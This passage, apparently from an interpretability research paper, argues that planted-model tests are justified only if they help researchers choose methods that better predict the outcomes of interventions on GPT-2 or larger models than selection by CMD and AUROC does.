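To justify the planted tests, researchers would need to show that the tests help them choose a method that better predicts the outcomes of new pairs of interventions on GPT-2 or a larger model. One group would choose a method by its CMD and AUROC, and another by its results on the planted models. If the second group's method predicted the outcomes no better than the first's, the planted tests would have failed at their purpose. Ranking methods differently from other benchmarks would not be enough to justify the tests, because a benchmark that measures something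 irrelevant can also produce different rankings.
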